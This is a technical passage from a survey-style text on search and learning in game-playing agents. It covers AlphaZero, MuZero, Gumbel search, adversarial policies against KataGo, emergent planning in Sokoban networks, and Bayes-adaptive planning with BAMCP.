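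Basic MCTS has no step that passes the outcome of an episode back to the early decisions that led to it. Training on the value target z adds this step, since even the first position of the game has the final result as its target. The training changes network weights instead of entries in a table, so it also affects the estimates for similar positions that have never come up.

In 100 games of chess at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. The result is surprising because UCT with a hand-written chess evaluation had been weak in experiments by Ramanujan and colleagues. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging evaluations works well with a neural network because its errors partly cancel, whereas minimax passes the largest error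 up to the root.

### From visit counts to a training target

A small search shows how the target differs from the network's first guess. Suppose a position has three moves and results run from 0 (loss) to 1 (win). Every simulation through move A returns 0.3, every simulation through move B returns 0.6, and c = 1.25.

At first N(s) = 1, so A scores 1.25 × 0.5, or about 0.63, while B scores 0.38 and C scores 0.25. The search picks A for the first three simulations. By then A's score has fallen to 0.61 and B's has risen to 0.75, so the search switches to B. B does well, so the search picks it for six simulations in a row before returning to A on the tenth.

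| Move | Network's probability | Average result | Visits | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | Unknown | 0 | 0 |

If the network predicted a value of 0.4 and the player goes on to win, the first term of the loss is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The second term is −(0.4 ln 0.5 + 0.6 ln 0.3), or about 1.00. It would fall to 0.67 if the network's probabilities matched the target exactly. After training, the network gives B a higher probability, so the next search of this position can use its simulations to look deeper into the line that starts with B.

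### The loop on the key-and-door level

The loop can be applied to the key-and-door level by setting z to the discounted return, with γ = 0.95, instead of a game result. After the first win, every state on the way to the door gets a positive target, whereas Q-learning needed 22 wins. If the player wandered for 300 moves before winning, the target for the starting cell is about 0.0000002, but the targets still rise along the route. Later searches can follow that rise and cut the detours. Eventually the value network approaches the true values, and the policy network learns to favor moves toward the key first and then toward the door.

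The loop stalls before the first win because every episode ends with z = 0. The network learns to predict 0 everywhere, so every simulation returns 0 and the scores depend only on the network's probabilities. In the three-move example, ten simulations that all return 0 give A five visits, B three and C two. The network learns nothing from the resulting target of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 because it already predicted those values.

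AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the root, so that the search sometimes tries moves to which the network gives a low probability. On this level, the noise would make the policy drift without pushing it towards the door. If falling into a pit reduced the score by a point, the loop would learn to avoid the pits but still learn nothing about the door.

This problem is less severe in board games. Self-play supplies an opponent as weak as the player, and some games end in a win even when both sides move almost at random. A player alone on a level has no such opponent and has to reach the door by luck or with outside help.

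### MuZero

Unlike AlphaZero, which must be given a simulator, its successor MuZero learns one. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) divides the agent into three functions that are trained together.

- The representation function h turns recent observations, such as screen images, into a list of numbers called the hidden state, s⁰.
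- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search runs entirely on hidden states and uses AlphaZero's selection rule. (The "constant" c in fact starts at 1.25 and reaches about 1.29 after 800 visits.) To train the model, MuZero takes a recorded stretch of play, computes the first hidden state, and applies g with the next five actions that the agent really took. After each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted probabilities with the search's visit shares, and the predicted value with a target. In Atari games the target is

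z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

where u₁ to uₙ are the next n real rewards and ν is the search's estimate of the value of the state that follows them. Training can therefore start before a long episode is over.

The hidden state only has to support predictions of reward, policy and value, so it need not contain enough information to redraw the screen. The model can leave out details such as the colour of a wall, which saves computation and avoids some of the errors of a simulator that predicts every pixel.

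On the key-and-door level, MuZero is at a disadvantage because its model isn't trained to predict the next state. Until the player has won at least once, the correct reward and value are 0 in every state, so training does little to make MuZero represent the key at all. A model that predicts the next state would at least learn that touching the key changes the player. This wouldn't be enough to find the door, but a search could build on it.

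MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where 100% is the level of human testers. R2D2, the best earlier agent, had a median of 1,921% after nearly twice as much play. MuZero outscored R2D2 in 42 of the games.

A variant called MuZero Reanalyze learns more from each episode by searching old positions again with the latest network, which gives new training targets without any new play. With a hundredth of MuZero's experience, it had a median score of 731%, compared with 431% for the best model-free agent given the same amount.

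Search may matter more for producing training targets than for choosing actions, as Hamrick and colleagues found in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. In *Muesli*, Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) matched MuZero's Atari results with an agent that learns a model but acts directly from its policy network, without a deep search.

### Targets from a handful of simulations

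Visit counts can be a bad target when there are few simulations. In the worked example, the search never tried C, so the target for C is 0. If C wins every time, training on this target would make the network worse, because the network's original policy is worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.53 and the target is worth only 0.48.

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example, in which search does worse than the network alone. The network again gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but now A and B are worth 0, C is worth 1, and the search has only two simulations. Sampling a move from the network's policy earns 0.2 on average. A search that examines the two most probable moves and plays the better one earns 0, because it never examines C.

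Their remedy is to choose the moves to examine partly at random, in a way that preserves the network's preferences.

1. For each move, the agent draws a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to log p(a).
2. It examines the n moves with the highest sums. This is equivalent to drawing n different moves from the network's policy, one after another.
3. Among these, it plays the move with the highest g(a) + log p(a) + σ(q(a)), where q(a) is the value found by the search and σ is any function that increases with q.

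The move with the highest sum in step 1 is an ordinary random draw from the network's policy. Any other move starts with a lower sum, so it can overtake that move in step 3 only if its value is higher. The agent therefore does at least as well on average as the network alone, provided the search's values are correct. In the example with two simulations, C is among the two moves drawn about 49% of the time. With the scale that Danihelka and colleagues use for σ in Go, the agent then almost always plays C, which raises the agent's expected result from 0.2 to about 0.49.

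When the agent can run more simulations than there are moves, it uses sequential halving. With 200 simulations and 16 moves, it divides 50 simulations among all 16, drops the worse half, divides another 50 among the remaining eight, and so on. This suits the root of the tree because, as Coulom had noted, only the final choice matters there.

The training target changes as well. In place of visit shares, Gumbel AlphaZero uses

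π′(a) ∝ p(a) e^σ(q(a))

and gives each unexamined move an estimate of the position's overall value. Moves that did better than expected gain probability, those that did worse lose some, and unexamined moves are treated as average. Suppose that estimate is 0.4 in the three-move example. With the scale used for Atari, the target becomes 0.20 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.14 for C, so the network still considers C next time.

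In 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, MuZero failed with four or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero again learned with two. On the full-size Go board with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero was at least as good as MuZero, so the change doesn't seem to hurt performance when simulations are plentiful.

For GVGAI-style games, the benefit would depend on how fast the network runs. Thirty simulations are more than enough to try each of five actions. But AlphaZero needed four of Google's specialised chips to run 800 simulations of chess in 40 ms, and an ordinary computer running a large network might manage only a few in that time.

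Danihelka and colleagues tested only games without chance events, apart from some randomness in the Atari controls. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) combines the method with Stochastic MuZero, whose tree has separate nodes for chance events. With two simulations per move, the combination learned the number puzzle *2048*, in which new tiles appear at random, but Stochastic MuZero alone did not. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) adapts the search to continuous actions, such as joint forces, by drawing a small set of candidates from the policy and searching only those. The guarantee still depends on reliable value estimates, which an agent lacks early in training.

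### Rolling-horizon evolution with networks

The same loop works when the planner evolves action sequences instead of growing a tree. *Learn a Prior for RHEA for Better Online Planning* (Tong, Liu and Li, 2019) adds a policy network and a value network to rolling-horizon evolution. The policy network generates the first population by choosing actions step by step in the simulator. The value network estimates the reward beyond the horizon, and a sequence's fitness is its simulated reward plus the discounted estimate.

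Once evolution has found the best sequence, its first action a* and its fitness R* become the training targets for the current state s. The loss is

−log p(a*|s) + ½ (R* − V(s))²

This resembles AlphaZero's loss, except that the policy learns from a single action instead of a distribution over actions, and the value target comes from the simulated plan instead of the real outcome.

Tong and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robots with continuous controls, comparing it with the model-free learner PPO and with plain RHEA, which looked either 20 or 50 steps ahead. The version with networks looked 20 steps ahead and evolved its sequences for five generations. The 50-step version of plain RHEA ran for 50 generations, so it used about 25 times as many simulated steps per move.

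| | RHEA, 20 steps | RHEA, 50 steps | PPO | RHEA with networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,891 | 2,681 | 897 | 3,229 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,857 | 17,586 | 1,669 | 3,162 |
| Hopper | 285 | 439 | 2,316 | 2,795 |
| Humanoid | 716 | 2,135 | 615 | 4,531 |
| Inverted pendulum | 321 | 1,000 | 809 | 1,000 |
| Double pendulum | 607 | 3,056 | 7,103 | 9,344 |
| Swimmer | 43 | 52 | 111 | 138 |
| Walker2d | 182 | 1,089 | 3,425 | 3,901 |

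The networks helped most where short-term reward was misleading. Hopper, a one-legged robot, earns more in the next few steps by leaning forward, but then it falls and the episode ends. Swimmer has to open its legs before it can push off again, which lowers its reward at first. Plain RHEA kept the legs nearly closed and got stuck, while the version with a value network opened them despite the lower reward and swam in a regular rhythm.

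On HalfCheetah, plain RHEA made the robot roll, which was the fastest way to move, and adding the networks made the result far worse. Tong and colleagues traced this to how they collected training examples. To collect them faster, the agent carried out the first half of each action sequence before planning again, which sometimes left the robot without enough speed to turn over. On Ant, the 20-step planner without networks also did best. So a learned prior can lead a planner away from a good solution it would otherwise have found.

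These robots receive a reward at every step, so the loop always has something to learn from. The results provide little evidence about tasks like the key-and-door level.

### General game playing

AlphaZero's designers chose its network and input format to suit board games. *Exploring a Learning Architecture for General Game Playing* (Gunawan, Ruan and colleagues) describes GGPZero, which builds a network automatically from a game's rules, written in the logical language of General Game Playing. The network has one input for every fact that can be true during the game, such as "cell 3 contains a cross". It outputs move probabilities and an expected score for each player, so GGPZero can handle games with more than two players, simultaneous moves, or shared goals.

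GGPZero did better than plain MCTS at some games and worse at others. With 50 simulations per move for each side, it won 86 of 100 games of *Breakthrough*, a pawn-racing game. It won 56 and lost 43 at *Connect Four*, but won only 11 and lost 27 at tic-tac-toe, which is small enough for plain MCTS to search well. In *Babel*, where three players build a tower together, GGPZero's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.64 with more training but stayed below MCTS's 0.78. Goldwaser and Thielscher's Generalised AlphaZero (2020), a similar system, also did badly in a cooperative game.

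GGPZero's lead in *Breakthrough* disappeared when both sides got more simulations or more time. Plain MCTS plays its rollouts to the end and scores them by the actual result, so more rollouts give a better estimate. GGPZero relies on its network's values, and more simulations don't correct wrong values until the search gets close to the end of the game. Gunawan and colleagues attribute the lost lead to insufficient training, and their networks were much smaller than AlphaZero's.

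Each game also needs its own network, because the inputs represent the facts of one particular game. A network trained on *Connect Four*, for example, has the wrong number of inputs for *Breakthrough*. Gunawan and colleagues regard finding a representation that works for any game as an open problem.

### The price of a new task

All the agents described so far improve from episode to episode on one task, but most start the next task with random weights. The table shows how much experience each agent used.

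| | Experience | Needed for a new task |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi, 21 million of Go | A simulator and a newly trained network |
| MuZero | 20 billion frames per Atari game | A newly trained network, including the model |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million frames per Atari game | The same |
| RHEA with networks | About 50,000 stored moves per robot, each chosen from about 200 simulations | A simulator and two newly trained networks |
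| GGPZero | Up to 1,000 rounds of self-play per game | The rules and a newly built and trained network |

Twenty billion Atari frames equal more than ten years of continuous play, and 200 million equal about 39 days. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games, which took nine hours for chess. Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020) estimate in *AI and Wargaming* that a single AlphaZero training run costs roughly $250,000 or more. They recommend planners such as MCTS and RHEA partly because these need no training for each new game.

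EfficientZero, a 2021 successor to MuZero, cut the experience needed to about two hours per Atari game and still reached roughly the level of human testers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes its efficiency to two changes. First, the agent uses self-supervised learning to train its model to predict the hidden state of the next real screen, so the model can learn even while every reward is zero. Second, it predicts the total reward over the next few steps, called the value prefix, which is easier to predict than the exact step on which each reward arrives. Two hours is still 24 times the practice that agents got in GVGAI's 2017 learning track, and EfficientZero also trains a separate network for each game.

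A single agent can learn from experience on many tasks. TD-MPC2 (2023), which plans with a learned model, trained one network on 80 simulated control tasks using hundreds of millions of recorded steps. The recordings came from agents that had each learned a single task, so the shared network didn't remove the need for that initial training. For a related new task, training can continue from the shared network's weights instead of starting from random ones.

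OptionZero (2025) adds to MuZero a network that learns short sequences of actions, called options, from the agent's own play, so one step of the search can cover several moves. On the key-and-door level, this would help the search look beyond ten steps once the agent had learned useful options. But OptionZero learns them separately for each game, and before the first win, nothing in its training favors options that lead to the key.

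### Practising on easier versions of one problem

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A language model suggests proof steps, a search combines them, and AlphaZero's algorithm trains the model on the proofs that Lean accepts. As on the key-and-door level, success comes only at the end, so searching on a hard problem may produce nothing to learn from. AlphaProof gets past this stall by training on variants of the problem.

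Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two stages of training for AlphaProof. For weeks before the contest, the system tried to prove or disprove millions of problems of varying difficulty. During the contest, it generated variations of each problem and kept training on its proofs of them until it found a full solution. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the second stage uses only the target problem and its variants, not the 80 million general problems from the first.

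A variant of a problem might ask for a proof only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit. Rute (2024), in a discussion among Lean users, reports these examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. The search can sometimes prove an easier variant when it cannot prove the full problem, and that proof may contain steps that the full problem also needs.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. The general training therefore helps with unfamiliar problems, but a hard problem may still require days of further training on that specific problem.

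The equivalent on the key-and-door level would be to practise with the door close to the key, then with the door further away. The agent that Justesen and colleagues trained on progressively harder *Frogs* levels won none of the human-made ones, which suggests that practice levels have to resemble the real task closely. A GVGAI agent can't make such levels for itself, because the framework only lets it copy a state and advance it, though it can practise from any state its simulations reach.

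## How much search helps a trained agent on unfamiliar tasks

A trained agent can use search to produce the targets its network learns from, to choose actions during training and so collect better experience, and to choose actions at test time. On a task the agent has never practised, only the third use is available. MuZero, which searches in a learned model, uses search in all three ways, so its scores alone don't show how much each contributes.

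In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated them by training versions of MuZero with some of the search removed. They used eight tasks: the Atari games *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Hero*, the small maze game *Minipacman*, *Sokoban*, 9×9 Go, and three simulated control tasks. Versions without full search computed their targets by looking one step ahead, or acted directly from their policy network. These are the median scores, on a scale where 0 is an untrained network and 100 is full MuZero.

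| What the agent used full search for | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7 |
| Training targets | 68.5 |
| Actions during training | 66.7 |
| Targets and actions during training | 90.3 |
| Targets and actions during training, and actions at test time | 100 |

The two uses of search during training gained about 20 points each, and together they gained about 44. Test-time search added only the last ten points. It was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum, but made little difference in most of the other tasks.

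Agents that trained with search trees only two moves deep still did reasonably well, even in *Sokoban* and Go. Using more simulations per move during training helped up to a point, after which performance on several tasks got worse. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, two simulations per move were enough for the agent to learn well.

Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test tasks, perhaps including *Sokoban*, don't require much sophisticated reasoning. The agents had also practised the tasks they were tested on, so their policy networks had already learned much of what a search could find. Search should therefore help more on an unfamiliar task.

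### New mazes

Hamrick and colleagues trained *Minipacman* agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but scores fell sharply beyond that.

Replacing the learned model with the game's real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But the scores levelled off well below those of an agent trained directly on the test mazes, and they began to fall at 3,125 simulations. The simulator made no errors, so the remaining errors came from the policy and value networks.

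Another experiment showed the value network's errors more directly. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action, even those to which the policy network gives a low probability. In *Sokoban*, five simulations try each of the five actions once, and the agent then plays the one with the highest value. The agent did much worse with this search than with the policy network alone, even when it used the real simulator. The value network is less accurate for the results of actions that the agent rarely takes, and choosing the highest value favours the action whose value the network overestimates most.

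The same thing could happen on the key-and-door level. Suppose a value network has learned where the door is, but not what a door looks like, and the door then moves to the opposite side of the level. The network still gives a value of nearly 1 to the cell beside the door's old position. A ten-step search with a perfect simulator leads the player there and keeps the player nearby, because no other state within reach has a higher value and the new door is too far away for any simulation to reach. A planner without a value function would wander and might find the door by luck.

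Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search guided by policy and value networks won't do well on a new task if the networks don't generalise to it, and may not be needed if they do. This seems too strong for the board games below, where networks that are already good play much better with search. The conclusion also applies only to search that relies on networks. The GVGAI planners are untrained and score states by the game's own points, so they have no learned errors to carry into a new game.

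Few recent experiments with learned models have measured how much search helps on unfamiliar tasks. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the search budgets of several planners that control simulated objects and robots from images. The budget needed to keep performance close to the original ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full one, depending on the planner and the task. On a reaching task, a planner called INTACT succeeded in 100% of episodes using 3.3% of its budget, and in 85% with its full budget. Model exploitation is a possible reason, since a longer search has more chances to find an error in the model. The experiments used new episodes of familiar tasks, and every planner still did some search.

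In real-time tasks, searching for longer also delays the action. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) describes agents that learn when extra simulations are worth the delay.

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) tests DreamZero, a robot model that generates video of the future along with its actions, on ten tasks absent from its training, such as untying shoelaces. DreamZero made 39.5% of the possible progress, compared with 16.3% for pretrained models that output actions without such video. The result is encouraging for prediction in general, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to planning.

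### Where MuZero's model is accurate

MuZero trains its model on its own play, so the model has little data about actions the agent seldom takes. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by comparing the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real task gave. It used three deterministic tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game *Breakout*.

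The predictions were very accurate over a few steps of the agent's usual behaviour but got worse over longer horizons. He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in the pole task. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the error. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training also gave poor estimates of the value of better policies that the same agent learned later. If a model's predictions are too inaccurate to identify a better policy, searching with it for longer won't help the agent find one.

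He and colleagues next searched in the model without the policy network's guidance, using random rollouts in place of the value network. This worked to some extent in the pole task and failed completely in the other two. Restoring the guidance helped, partly because it steered the search towards actions that the model predicts well. The search then did better than the policy network alone in the pole and landing tasks, but by much less than with the real simulator. In *Breakout* it did no better than the policy network.

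Full MuZero, with its value network, played much better than its policy network alone in all three tasks. So test-time search can help even with a flawed model, as long as the search stays close to what the agent already does. On an unfamiliar task, however, the policy network may assign low probability to the right actions and so steer the search away from them.

MuZero's standard training does not include predicting the next screen, but this does not seem to explain the overall pattern. When Hamrick and colleagues added that requirement, the model became slightly more accurate and the pattern stayed the same. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) varied the weight of a similar requirement in Go and *Breakout* and found no clear effect on playing strength.

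### Blind spots in Go programs

Go programs have an exact simulator, so any mistakes come from the networks or from too little search. KataGo is a very strong open-source Go program trained by self-play, much like AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained only to beat KataGo. The attacker trained on games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network to predict its replies. This training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

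The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A human expert learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

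More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won most games. It won 97.3% of them when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

AlphaZero's designers suggested that averaging works well in search because a network's errors partly cancel. They can't cancel if the network makes the same error in nearly every position the search examines. While the ring is on the board, most simulations return the same overconfident value, whichever moves they follow. The search corrects the value only if enough simulations reach the capture, and the policy network may assign a low probability to the moves that lead to it.

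KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings as the starting point for a small share of its training games. This stopped the original attack, but Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 simulations. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was a later version of KataGo, the second was nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other, and the third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's. Each defender ran 65,536 simulations per move against an attacker trained to beat it.

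| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions with rings (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers still used rings, with variations in size and shape that hardly matter to a human player. Tseng and colleagues therefore doubt that the type of network is the cause. They suspect self-play, since a program that only plays opponents like itself may never have to learn how to handle a ring.

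Search defended well against some attacks. A new attacker won 81% of games against the defender from the nine-round experiment when the defender used 512 simulations, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Finding errors that remain after millions of simulations takes a deliberate attacker. Ordinary unfamiliar tasks aren't designed to exploit the agent, but they can still take it outside its experience, and extra search can't be relied on to make up for that.

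### Trading training for search

In board games without such an attacker, search reliably makes trained agents stronger. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the 9×9 board, he also varied the search tree at test time from 1 to 512 nodes. With ten times as much training computation, an agent could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, for example with a tree of 10 nodes instead of 150.

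Whether to add training or search depends on how often the agent will play. Let T be the compute used for the original training and s the compute used for the original search for one move. Training ten times as much uses an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of s on every move, so it reduces total compute after about 9.6 T/s moves. For a game the agent will play only a few times, adding search takes less compute than adding training.

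This applies only where the trade-off has been measured, and Jones tested each network on the board size it trained on. An untrained agent would have no useful values to search with. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength grows similarly with training computation in *Connect Four* and *Pentago*, but there too each agent plays the game it trained on.

Language models can gain from search too. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a model on positions from four games, with move values calculated by strong game programs. Given a position as text, the model lists the legal moves with their values, and it can write out the position that follows a move. MCTS can therefore run on the model's output without a separate simulator, although the researchers used one for Hex.

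The table shows Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. Plain MCTS with 100 simulations and random rollouts has a rating of 0 in each game. Chess960 is chess with a shuffled starting position.

| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 | *Connect Four* | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,367 | 1,278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 1,435 | 1,377 | 342 | 884 |
| 500 | 1,592 | 1,506 | 445 | 1,048 |
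| 1,000 | 1,633 | 1,561 | 499 | Not tested |
| 2,000 | 1,707 | 1,602 | Not tested | Not tested |

In chess, 2,000 simulations raised the rating by 340 points, equivalent to scoring about 88% against the same model without search. Part of the first jump in *Connect Four* and Hex may come from a difference in how moves were rated. In those games, the version without search used each move's most likely value, while the versions with search used the average over all possible values. In chess, switching from the most likely value to the average added 50 points by itself.

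The model also handled unfamiliar positions. Almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 of its chess games were in its training data. On randomly generated boards that would never occur in normal play, it chose a legal move and predicted the next position correctly 99.6% of the time. Unlike MuZero's model, it was trained directly to predict the next position, using a large and varied collection of examples. But these positions still came from games it had trained on. A game that nobody has played before would have no such collection and no strong program to supply the values.

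Schultz and colleagues also trained a version of the model that writes out a small search tree as text before it chooses a move. Its chess rating rose as the tree grew. In one position, the model first ranked a non-winning move highest, then found the only winning move after looking one step further. The model has learned to carry out this search itself, without an outside program.

### Planning inside a network

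A network can even learn to plan without seeing any examples of search. The clearest evidence comes from DRC networks, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, playing *Sokoban*. A DRC network has a memory laid out like the game's grid and updates it several times before each move. Researchers train it by model-free learning, without a simulator or search tree, yet it has matched or beaten MuZero at the game.

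In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans in this memory. They trained simple classifiers to read the part of the memory for one square and predict which way a box would next leave that square. Together, the predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets, often well before the player had moved. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the predicted routes became more accurate, so the network was using the extra time to improve its plan.

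Bush and colleagues tested whether the routes in the player's memory affect its moves or merely predict them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the memory to favour the long one. With edits to the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along a longer route in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

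In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some of its weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits a wall, a negative signal passes back along it and erases the last few steps, making room for another route. The weights encode how each push changes a box's position, so they contain part of a forward model.

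An agent may not need a separate planner if it can practise on many similar levels. Bush and colleagues trained an agent on 250 million moves, and it still formed plans when levels had extra boxes or when walls appeared and disappeared during play. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after they made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong.

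All of these levels follow the rules of *Sokoban*. If the rules changed so that the player could pull boxes as well as push them, a supplied simulator would show the effect in its first few simulations, but the network's weights would still encode the old rules. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in *Minipacman* and in a different type of network playing *Sokoban*, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment.

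## Choosing actions for the information they bring to later episodes

If the rules of *Sokoban* changed so that the player could pull boxes, an agent with a learned simulator could discover this only by trying to pull one in the real game. Its simulator still predicts that pulling does nothing, so planning gives the agent no reason to try. Running more simulations doesn't help because they all use the same outdated model. The agent needs a way to value an action for the information it would provide.

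### The untried door

Suppose a level has a safe route that gives a reward of 0.5 in every episode, and a door that the agent has never opened. There is a 40% chance that the door gives a reward of 1 every time. Otherwise it always gives 0. The agent plays ten episodes and can take one route in each.

A planner that works with averages values the door at 0.4 and takes the safe route. Nothing on that route changes its estimate of the door, so it makes the same choice ten times and earns 5. Now suppose the agent opens the door in the first episode and takes the better route in the other nine. It earns 10 if the door pays and 4.5 if it doesn't, so the expected total is

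0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7

Opening the door lowers the expected reward of the first episode by 0.1 and raises that of every later episode from 0.5 to 0.7. Whether to open it therefore depends on how many episodes remain. In the last episode, opening the door is a mistake. With two episodes left, it is worthwhile, because the expected total reward is 1.1 rather than 1. With ten left, it would be worthwhile even if the chance of a reward were only 10%.

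A planner that ends its simulations when the episode ends can't count this gain, however well it plays the episode.

### Beliefs as part of the state

The Bayes-adaptive formulation solves this by adding the agent's beliefs to the state. Let b be the probability the agent gives to the door paying, and V_n(b) the best expected total with n episodes left. Then

V_n(b) = max { 0.5 + V_(n−1)(b), b (1 + V_(n−1)(1)) + (1 − b) V_(n−1)(0) }

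The first option, the safe route, leaves b unchanged, while the second, the door, moves b to 1 or 0. For b = 0.4 and n = 10, opening the door is worth 6.7, so the planner opens it without a separate rule for exploring.

In general, the agent doesn't know which model M of the task is true, but it can give each one a probability P(M | h) based on its history h of actions and outcomes. The chance that action a leads from s to s′ is then

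P(s′ | s, h, a) = Σ P(M | h) P_M(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over all the models the agent considers possible. After the move, the new outcome becomes part of h. All these probabilities are known even though the true model isn't, so the agent faces an ordinary planning problem in a larger set of states.

The set of possible histories or belief states is usually far too large to search in full. If a game has five actions with two possible outcomes each, there are 10 billion histories of ten moves, compared with 9.8 million action sequences. Even a level with 20 untried doors has about 3.5 billion belief states, since each door may be known to give a reward, known not to, or still unknown. Arumugam and Griffiths note in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) that exact solutions are often impractical to compute even for the simplest kinds of task.

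### BAMCP

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) applied Monte Carlo Tree Search to this larger problem in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*. Their planner, BAMCP (Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning), repeats four steps before each real move.

1. It draws one model at random according to its current beliefs.
2. It simulates actions in that model, using the UCT formula to move down the tree. Each node stands for a history, so different outcomes of the same action lead to different nodes.
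3. Below the tree, it continues with a rollout in the same model. In the main experiments, half the rollout's moves were random and the rest followed Q-learning estimates from real play.
4. It adds the result to the averages along the path and discards the model.

Suppose 1,000 simulations begin by opening the untried door. About 400 use a model in which the door gives a reward. These reach the node "opened, rewarded", where the door gives a reward in every simulation, so the search learns to open it again. The other 600 reach a different node, where the search learns to take the safe route. Because the tree separates the models by outcome, BAMCP never has to recalculate its beliefs during a simulation. With more simulations, the average for opening the door approaches 6.7.

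This wouldn't work with the open-loop trees common in GVGAI, or with rolling-horizon evolution, because both choose a sequence of actions that doesn't depend on what happens along the way. The best fixed sequence that starts with the door opens it once and then takes the safe route nine times, for an expected total of 4.9. That is less than 5, so such a planner would leave the door closed even if it drew a new model for every simulation.

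BAMCP converges on the best action given the agent's beliefs, but it can be slow when the choice is close. In one test, the agent chose repeatedly between a sure payment of 0.5 and a slot machine that paid 1 with unknown probability. Even when the agent estimated that probability at only 0.47, the machine could be the better choice because it might turn out to pay more than 0.5 on average. But the long-run values of the two choices were 10.088 and 10.084, and UCT needs many simulations to detect such a small difference.

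Guez and colleagues also compared BAMCP with other methods that keep beliefs about the task. These are the total rewards on two grids, each with one rewarding cell, and in a maze where the player collects flags.

| | 5×5 grid | 10×10 grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965 |
| BFS3 (a different tree search over beliefs) | 66.0 | 10.4 | 241 |
| SBOSS (combines several sampled models optimistically) | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671 |
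| BEB (adds a bonus for novelty) | 67.5 | 10.0 | 185 |

An older method scored 818 in the maze, though its planning time is unknown. BAMCP had up to 1.5 seconds per move, about 37 times GVGAI's limit, even though the maze has only 264 states. Sampling only the parts of a model that a simulation used made BAMCP 35 times faster in the maze.

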